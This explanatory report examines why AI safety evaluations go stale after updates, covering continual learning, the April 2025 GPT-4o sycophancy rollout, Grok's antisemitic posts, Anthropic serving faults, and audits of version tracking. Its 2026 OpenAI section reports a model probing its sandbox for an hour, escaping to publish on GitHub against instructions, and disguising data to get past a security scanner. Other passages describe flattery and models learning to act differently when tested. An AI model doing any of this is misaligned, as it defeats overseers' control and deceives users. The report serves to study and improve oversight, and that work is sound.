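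In a longer simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds of customer service, then became much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the clean result at round 50 was still a poor forecast for round 60.

Some agents also rewrite their own instructions. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that can update the files containing their policies, procedures and memory summaries. It focuses on harm that occurs without an attacker, such as when an agent overgeneralizes from a user's feedback or from success on one task.

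Safety declined more slowly in agents that retrain their own weights. Shao and colleagues examined models that had improved their coding by setting and solving their own problems. All the models they tested in this group became less safe, although the problems included no openly harmful material. Safety tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline over 200 training steps. Additional safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

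### When learning never stops

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why one-off evaluation is a problem for models that keep learning after release. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before testing it, so the test result describes the released model until the next update. If the weights instead change with every conversation, users are soon using a model that nobody has tested, and there is no obvious time to test it again.

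Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people, and it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognize when it is being tested and behave more cautiously then. Continuous testing only partly solves these problems, because the model could learn from the tests as well.

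These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Initiative says that this kind of learning has not reached frontier models at scale. The self-training results support its concern that safety can decline without any harmful data. The medical comparisons and the null result for Qwen3.8-27B suggest that the decline would vary greatly between systems.

The memory experiments are a reason to extend the argument to memory and document retrieval. The Initiative explicitly excludes both because they leave the weights unchanged and a provider can delete a harmful document. That does make the damage easier to undo, but someone has to notice it first. The Initiative also describes evaluations as having a half-life, which suggests that they lose value gradually. In the refund simulation, however, the evaluation stayed accurate until a single event made it wrong.

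As a remedy, the Initiative proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update. Wang and colleagues' results are encouraging, since their method gave an early warning at 5% bad data. Kadadekar's are less so, since four kinds of internal measurement failed to single out the dangerous versions. Wang and colleagues also looked for a feature already known to cause the failure, and developers will rarely know which feature causes a new one.

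### How far commercial updates are similar

The experiments probably overstate the danger of a typical commercial update. Researchers who study emergent misalignment train on bad answers, often with a small model and a single training run, and don't repair the resulting model. A large provider would normally mix in safety training and test the new version before release. Researchers also choose changes they expect to have an effect, so the share of harmful updates in these studies is not an estimate of the share in commercial practice.

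Some of these conditions are still common outside the laboratory. Businesses fine-tune models, and Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command. They might not repeat the original developer's safety tests. Large providers can also reward bad behaviour by accident, which is why Wang and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks.

Re-testing is good at detecting large changes in familiar contexts, such as a rise from 1 failure in 160 to 33 in 160. It works less well for the rare failures that forecasts are often about. Suppose an update doubles a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the developer runs 3,000 tests on each version. The developer should expect three failures from the old version and six from the new one, but about one time in five the new version will fail no more often than the old one. Re-testing also doesn't help if the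 tests leave out the contexts that the update affected. OpenAI had tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but still had to withdraw it.

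## Reports of deployed services that changed behaviour after an update

When a public service starts to behave differently, its operator often has to work out what changed, whereas researchers in the experiments on changed models choose the change and know when they made it. In four cases, including the withdrawn GPT-4o update, operators have published enough detail to compare what they tested with what went wrong.

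### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

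The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change gave the model's reinforcement learning a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably increased the flattery further because people often prefer agreeable replies.

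OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured flattery, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user trial and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

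OpenAI's trial of the update with real users was probably the most representative test it ran, because people brought their own conversations. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well on those measures, and adding more users would only have measured its popularity more precisely. Forecasting flattery requires a grading procedure that counts flattery as a failure, which OpenAI didn't have. Anyone relying on the previous version's record was also wrong to assume that the failure mechanism was stable, because the update made flattery more likely in everyday conversations.

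OpenAI watched early use and read feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the update. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty update for up to five days.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes the flattery to training, but it also edited the prompt during the episode, so comparing the prompts can't show how much each contributed.

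OpenAI afterwards started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### Grok receives old instructions, July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed software outside the model. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot began adding discarded instructions to the text the model received at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours later.

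xAI said it normally tests a new model on its own, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including its system prompt and tools, with simulated users of the kinds found on X. That second stage resembles real use more closely than a test of the bare model does. But it couldn't reveal the effect of instructions that a later code change would add. The statement mentions no warning before the update went live.

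Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. They then tested the instructions with parts removed and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way. These lines led Grok to produce more hate speech in threads that already contained it.

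If this explanation is right, the assumption of a stable failure mechanism was wrong even though the model's weights had not changed. xAI also said that no other service using its Grok models was affected, which fits a fault in the software around the bot. The mix of contexts may have changed too. xAI said it disabled the bot because of increased abuse, so some people who had seen the first replies were probably trying to provoke more. A forecast that treats the mix of users as independent of the system will miss cases where a change to the system attracts users who make its effects worse.

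The upstream code may not have been the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's statement gives no figures from its experiments, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, which is harder to explain as imitation of hateful threads.

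A few days later, the episode caused another failure, this time in Grok 4, a newer model. According to an xAI notice reproduced in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". This was a context shift, because the search results had changed since the question could have been tested. xAI adjusted the prompts again.

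### Faults in Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic said it never lowers the models' quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Models affected | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
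| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Servers sometimes gave unsuitable words or characters a high probability | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

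The first fault took longer to fix on other platforms, and Amazon's service did not get the full fix until 18 September. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Before such changes, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries the new software on a small group first. None of these checks revealed the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Users began complaining in early August, but engineers couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read.

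The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change.

The early stage was hard to detect because so few requests were misrouted. If misrouted requests failed ten times as often as others, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate by only 7%, while misrouting 16% would raise it to 2.4 times the normal rate. A developer who repeated the release tests on correctly configured servers would have seen no change at either point.

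The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, later messages in the conversation usually went there too, so some users repeatedly received poor answers while others noticed nothing.

In December 2024, engineers found that their software occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But it had been hiding the deeper compiler error, which appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Removing the workaround was the kind of bad fix that Littlewood and Strigini warned about, though the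 engineers had good reason to think it would make the system more accurate.

Even the operator, Anthropic, took time to establish what had happened. On 9 September, Willison (2025) copied an interim notice that listed two faults and dated the second from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had separately reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which fits the postmortem's dates of 25 to 28 August for those models. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models and reported that mitigations were in place. An analyst comparing failure rates before and after each fault would have had to revise the dates several times.

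All three faults changed how the model failed, although its weights and instructions stayed the same. Anthropic describes degraded quality but does not report any harmful content. It gives the share of requests sent to the wrong servers but not the share of answers that were worse because of it. The account is good evidence that serving software can alter a model's behaviour for weeks, but it reveals little about how much such faults add to safety risks. Anthropic's remedy was to develop more sensitive evaluations and run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

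### A long-running model leaves its sandbox, 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes two incidents in which a model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. Employees were already using it for real work when it failed, though it was never a public service.

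In one report, OpenAI asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions were to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model tried to follow the contest's instructions, but its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked it. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its work.

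OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. A company can stop new flattering replies by withdrawing a chatbot update, but it can't take back a published discovery that others have already used.

In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending. Its reasoning and its messages to the user both stated that it was trying to get round the scanner.

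Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such a barrier, and in the GitHub case they had given up on the submission. Tests designed for those models therefore provided little evidence about what happens after an hour of further attempts. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. Its controls checked each action separately, but some of the unwanted results came from a series of actions that each looked acceptable.

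A low failure rate per action can be misleading when sessions are long. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of breaking a rule, a session of ten actions has a 0.1% chance of at least one violation and a session of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance. The true increase may be steeper, because a model that has forgotten its instructions or run into an obstacle is more likely to break a rule than one that has just started. The assumption that the tests were a representative sample of use failed because late stages of long sessions made up almost none of the tests but a large share of the use.

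Monitoring during limited internal use revealed the problems, and OpenAI paused access. It gives no dates for the pause or the restart, except that access had been back for "several weeks" by 20 July. Before restoring it, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new tests from the observed failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and to take fewer unauthorised actions.
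- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for a user to check.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. Because the replay used known failures, it shows that the safeguards detect patterns similar to those that prompted them, but not how often new patterns will appear. One action OpenAI classed as low-severity was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so a severity scale based on outcomes could make the safeguards look better than they are.

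OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since access returned, but without the number of sessions, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious evasions. With 300 sessions, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of up to 1%.

The episode supports OpenAI's argument for starting with limited access, because the company could stop a small group of users before the problems spread. But having fewer users didn't restrict what the model could reach, and one of its unauthorised actions still became public.

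### Why these cases can't give a failure rate for updates

All four accounts exist because something visible went wrong. No operator says how many comparable changes it made without trouble, so the accounts don't show what share of changes were bad. If these four were the only bad ones, they could be 10% of 40 changes or 0.1% of 4,000, and the accounts are equally consistent with both.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to giving a track record of updates, mentioning five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the update OpenAI withdrew was one of the five and the other four were harmless, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to track records would give a 71% chance that the next such update is harmless. But nobody has shown that the other four were harmless, and five is a very small sample.

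The selection also favours failures that users can easily notice. Users complain within hours or days if a model praises Hitler or puts Thai characters in an English answer, but they might never complain if a rare failure rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations. Reported cases may therefore overstate how often updates go badly while omitting the rare failures that a risk forecast is meant to predict. They also leave out updates whose failure rates rose or fell as the developer had forecast, which would be the best evidence that forecasting works. The operators wrote these accounts themselves, so outsiders can't check most of the causes they give.

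### Asking public services the same questions again

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by testing a service on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. In the best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. OpenAI offered these versions under separate dates, so the study measures differences between named versions and does not show that OpenAI changed any of them silently.

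| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime, when asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Same, without the request to reason | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Writes code that runs and passes tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Same, after the researchers removed text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% |
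| Same, with a well-known trick for getting round refusals | 78% | 31% |

Readers disputed whether results like those in the first and third rows showed a loss of ability or only a change in format and habits. For code, the paper's figures suggest a change in format. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when a machine ran the reply unedited. With the marks removed, more of the programs were correct than in March. The drop still counts as a failure for anyone whose software expected bare code.

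The prime-number result is less clear. In June, GPT-4 mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). Half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%. That score depended on the mix of questions, as the model would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and nearly 100% on a test of only composites. It may still have been able to identify primes by reasoning step by step, but it no longer did so when asked, and users would have received the wrong answers.

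In the safety test, GPT-4 answered fewer of the 100 sensitive questions in June than in March. GPT-3.5 answered eight instead of two, but that increase is small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues also found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions differed between the two versions, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

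Such a comparison of an unchanged model with itself is called a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls these figures the closest published counterpart of its own null test. It also notes that none of the studies of deployed models it reviews states the smallest change the study could detect. A study that reports no change may therefore have been too small to detect one. Reported changes are not always large. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most changes were below 5%.

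#### Changes under an unchanged name

More recent studies have found different behaviour under the same model name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested ChatGPT-5 through its API in October 2025 and compared their results with another project's results from August on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

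Fourteen conversations is a small sample, an AI model graded both sets, and different teams ran them. But ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. OpenAI can point the name of the model whose results changed to an updated version, so users had no promise that it would stay fixed. The change was an improvement in this case, so a forecast based on the August results would have greatly overestimated the risk.

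The same study found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat application, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Most researchers test through the programming interface because they can automate it, so their tests may not represent what ordinary users receive. No single correction would fix this bias, because its direction differs between the two models.

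A change to a service can also affect one measure but not a related one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated its June tests in August with the same model identifier. One component of the model's bias had halved, while another was exactly the same. The conditions under which the model reasoned before answering had also changed. It reasoned first in 59% of repeated trials in June, and in all of them in the August setup that the researchers used to recover the earlier behaviour. This could matter for safety tests, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that one deliberately damaged model gave normal-looking answers when it reasoned first and misaligned answers when it didn't.

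#### Twice a day for a month

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the newest of these studies and has the most closely spaced measurements. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked four chatbots, one of them at two effort settings, to score 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. Each configuration answered twice a day through the ordinary chat interface, producing 16,500 judgements in total. Three of the four chatbots changed noticeably during the month.

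| Chatbot | When | What changed | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September | Average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed option, then a missing one |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments grew 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested | Nothing, unless the user asked for its knowledge cutoff |
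| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Scores of zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at the lower effort setting | Nothing |

Apart from these episodes, the chatbots were fairly stable. Two answers from the same chatbot on the same day differed by between 0.27 and 0.55 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Answers from consecutive days differed slightly more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the questions each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral. Most of Mistral's increase came from the single change on 27 September, so a trend curve fitted to its results would have wrongly shown a gradual drift.

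According to Vasilyev's summary, Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models almost daily during the 2024 American election season and found both gradual drift and sudden changes. Some of the sudden changes matched known updates, while others had no explanation. Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small political shift to the right and more hedging, often when a new version was released.

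These studies mostly measure political judgements, and a chatbot whose answers about a president's legacy become less certain hasn't necessarily become more or less likely to help with a crime. But the studies do show how easily an occasional test can miss a change. A monthly check of Opus 5 on a random day of Vasilyev's study would have had a one-in-six chance of falling on one of the five unusual days, and would otherwise have missed the change.

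The cause of that episode is still unknown. The two effort settings changed together, so the cause probably lay in something they shared. The unusual answers stopped on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the company's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July. Vasilyev found the five days by looking through the results, which makes it more likely that the pattern was due to chance. However, 11 of 12 measures also showed a statistically significant difference between all the days before the release and all the days after.

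## Audits of whether the tested version is the served version

Vasilyev found that Claude Opus 5 answered differently for five days in September 2026 but could not tell whether Anthropic had changed anything. Outsiders who try to score a company's risk forecasts have the same problem. If a developer forecasts ten failures per 100,000 conversations for a new model and an independent researcher measures 30 three months later, the forecast may have been poor, or it may have been accurate for a system the developer has since replaced. The researcher might also be sampling two systems at once. If half the conversations go to a version that fails ten times in 100,000 and half to one that fails 50 times, the measured rate is 30, which is not the rate of either version. A forecast that matches the measurement is just as hard to interpret, because an unannounced change can offset a forecasting error.

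### From a published test to a live answer

To score the forecast, the researcher needs a published evaluation that names the snapshot the developer tested, meaning one fixed version that outsiders can still call. The researcher also needs a way to check that the answers come from that snapshot, with the same instructions and filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall call the full connection between the evaluation and the answers a chain of custody. They also include the content policy that applied to the snapshot, which matters for scoring because a new policy can change what counts as a failure.

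Many programs call a model by an alias, a name that the provider can point to a new model at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its release notes list ten releases under that name in 19 months, so the updates were not silent, but a customer who recorded only the name would have no record of which model had answered.

After ten releases, and so nine changes, a test of the first model would provide little assurance about the latest one. If a developer is 95% sure that the first model's failure rate is below some ceiling, and 90% sure that each new model is no worse than the last, the union bound guarantees only a 5% probability that the tenth model's failure rate is below that ceiling.

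Requesting a snapshot by its full name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, avoids an alias that the provider can point to a different model. But the provider could still change a filter or system prompt without renaming the snapshot.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published scores for nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that run models from several developers. The scorecard has 29 questions for the companies, including whether a customer can pin an exact version, whether the change log describes changes in behaviour, and how much notice the company gives before it retires a model. It has four separate questions for the hosts.

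One rater scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries justified the scores but did not rescore the companies, so the study doesn't show how often two raters would disagree. When no company earned a point on a question, the researchers searched the documentation for counterexamples before accepting the zero.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although access to Meta's service was restricted for part of the study. The scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals.

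| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
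| Lets outsiders trace a response to a specific evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish many test results, but outsiders can't match them to the live service. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives separate safety scores for several variants. It names the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but programmers send requests to dated snapshots, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

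Anthropic came closest to a complete chain of evidence linking the tested version to the served one. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model has a fixed identifier. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is sensible for a worst-case forecast because it makes an underestimate less likely, but it doesn't measure the version that people use.

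Release notes have a similar gap. Eight of the nine companies publish them, and they cover launches and prices well. Far fewer describe changes in how an existing model behaves. (The paper gives the number as both four and three in the same sentence.)

Hosts can add further differences. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Together AI, which runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, was the only host to disclose the precision at which it stores a model's weights. Groq runs the same model without disclosing the precision. A forecaster would want to know which format a host uses because some compressed formats greatly reduced refusals in the experiments on changed models.

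Replicate, another host, makes versions easier to track by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a code that is computed from the files and changes whenever they do. An evaluator can record the hash and call the same version later, but presumably still has to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the hash.

Many outsiders may not have permission to check whether a company serves the version that was tested. Six of the nine companies have terms that either ban benchmarking or forbid competing uses so broadly that they could rule out benchmarking too. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, although it had the second-highest score. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for researchers who test services in good faith and publish their methods.

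### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. It looked for a versioned name for the evaluated system, a version identifier visible to programmers, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests. None of the 13 met its full standard for a chain of custody. The two audits probably cover many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

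The study also probed live services in four ways:

- It examined answers that steer a user towards something safer without refusing. A test that counts only refusals could record such an answer as a failure.
- It compared DeepSeek V3 at several endpoints, the addresses through which programmers reach a model.
- It compared answers in different languages within a single deployment.
- It repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation, so that an unchanged system should keep giving the same answers.

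Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The study concludes that nobody can cleanly attribute these differences to a particular mechanism, because no public record links the live system to a specific evaluated version.

Variation between languages can occur without any system change. The failure probability q(c) may depend on the language, which a forecast can allow for if the tests contain the right mix of languages. Variation between endpoints suggests that the name DeepSeek V3 covers several systems, each of which needs its own forecast. Only the 30-day probe directly concerns the assumption of a stable failure mechanism, and a changed answer is weak evidence of an update because answers can change for other reasons. The compiler error at Anthropic, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the servers processed together.

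*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case in which the same model name and version string produced different refusal behaviour on two serving routes. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged instructions, while no refusal on the other route did. The caller can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of software supplied it.

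Researchers have tried to identify models from their answers alone. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, statistical tests on a model's text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, such as a slightly compressed version. Tests that use the model's word probabilities fail because those probabilities vary between runs even when the model is unchanged.

*Trust from afar* reports more success in experiments with GPT-2, a small, older model. Detection depended more on the choice of questions than on the kind of alteration. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, went undetected by every ordinary set of questions, but a single query designed to look for triggers revealed it. The paper acknowledges that no statistical test can rule out a provider switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof to each response.

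That would protect against a dishonest provider, but most forecast scoring doesn't need that protection. An honest provider could solve much of the problem by naming the tested snapshot in its system card and returning a version number for the whole system, including prompts and filters, with every response.

### How large a change requires new evidence

Even with perfect version records, someone has to decide which changes make an old test result unusable. Repeating every test after every prompt edit would be expensive, and a public log of every edit might make the important ones hard to find. The table compares Abraham and Bucknall's three proposed triggers with a European code of practice and an American scheme for medical devices.

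| Rule | Change that counts | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift trigger | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component trigger | Any change to system prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets or tokenizers (which split text into pieces) | Disclosure within a fixed period |
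| European code | Anything that materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | New risk assessment and updated report |
| US device plan | A significant modification that the approved plan doesn't cover | New submission to the regulator |

#### The three triggers

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a provider only needs to know that it has changed something. The other two triggers depend on test results. A provider can't know whether an update has crossed the capability threshold until it has run at least some of the tests that crossing the threshold would require, so in practice this trigger needs a set of screening tests that take less work to run.

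Screening tests are poor at detecting changes in the rate of rare failures. If an update doubles a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a provider needs about 23,500 tests of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Drift thresholds also have to allow for ordinary noise. In Kaya's null test, up to 10% of the grader's verdicts changed even though the overall rates stayed about the same. A threshold set too low would often flag harmless updates, but a higher one could miss a harmful change confined to a few contexts.

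Abraham and Bucknall say their numerical thresholds are illustrative. They also warn that providers may tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts changes. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this risk.

#### The European code of practice

The European Union has a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their legal duties for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, in which they explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation.

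A company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The chapter's examples include:

- material changes to the model's capabilities or propensities, through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
- material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- serious incidents or near misses, including those involving a similar model;
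- developments that undermine the external validity of the tests, meaning how well their results carry over to real use.

If the company is deliberately changing the model, it has to finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring the full process before a significant update. If something else prompts the new assessment, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of it.

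The chapter is broader than the three triggers because the European rule also counts a change in use. In the earlier example, failures rose ninefold when users took up file work, although the system stayed the same. None of the triggers would detect this, because no component changed and a fixed set of prompts can't reflect new habits. The European rule therefore addresses both assumptions behind a forecast, that the sample is representative and that the failure mechanism is stable.

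The chapter is less definite about how large a change must be to require a new report. Abraham and Bucknall object that legal frameworks use words such as "material" without tying them to clear behavioural thresholds. European guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but mainly for fine-tuning. The chapter also covers only systemic risks, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not require a new report if the developer's case about those risks still held.

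As a backstop, companies have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk. The last exception resembles φ, the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one. The chapter requires companies to justify the comparison, but the mathematical results showed that this is hard to do for retrained weights.

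An updated report still might not help an independent researcher, because the company may send it to the AI Office through a secure channel instead of publishing it. The company normally has five business days after confirming an update to deliver it. The regulator could then have a documented link between a change and its assessment that is unavailable to the public.

#### Changes approved in advance

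Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new marketing submission when they significantly modify an approved device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. This is awkward for makers who expect to adjust their AI software repeatedly, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

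The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

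The manufacturer still needs evidence for each change. The plan specifies that evidence, and is written before the manufacturer has results to defend or a release date to meet. For a forecast, this would mean agreeing on how to support φ before making the update.

A chatbot provider could write such a plan for a narrow change, like a filter that can only replace a reply with a refusal. Retraining a general-purpose model would be much harder to cover. For instance, a plan for fine-tuning on code would probably not have included tests for emergent misalignment in other subjects.

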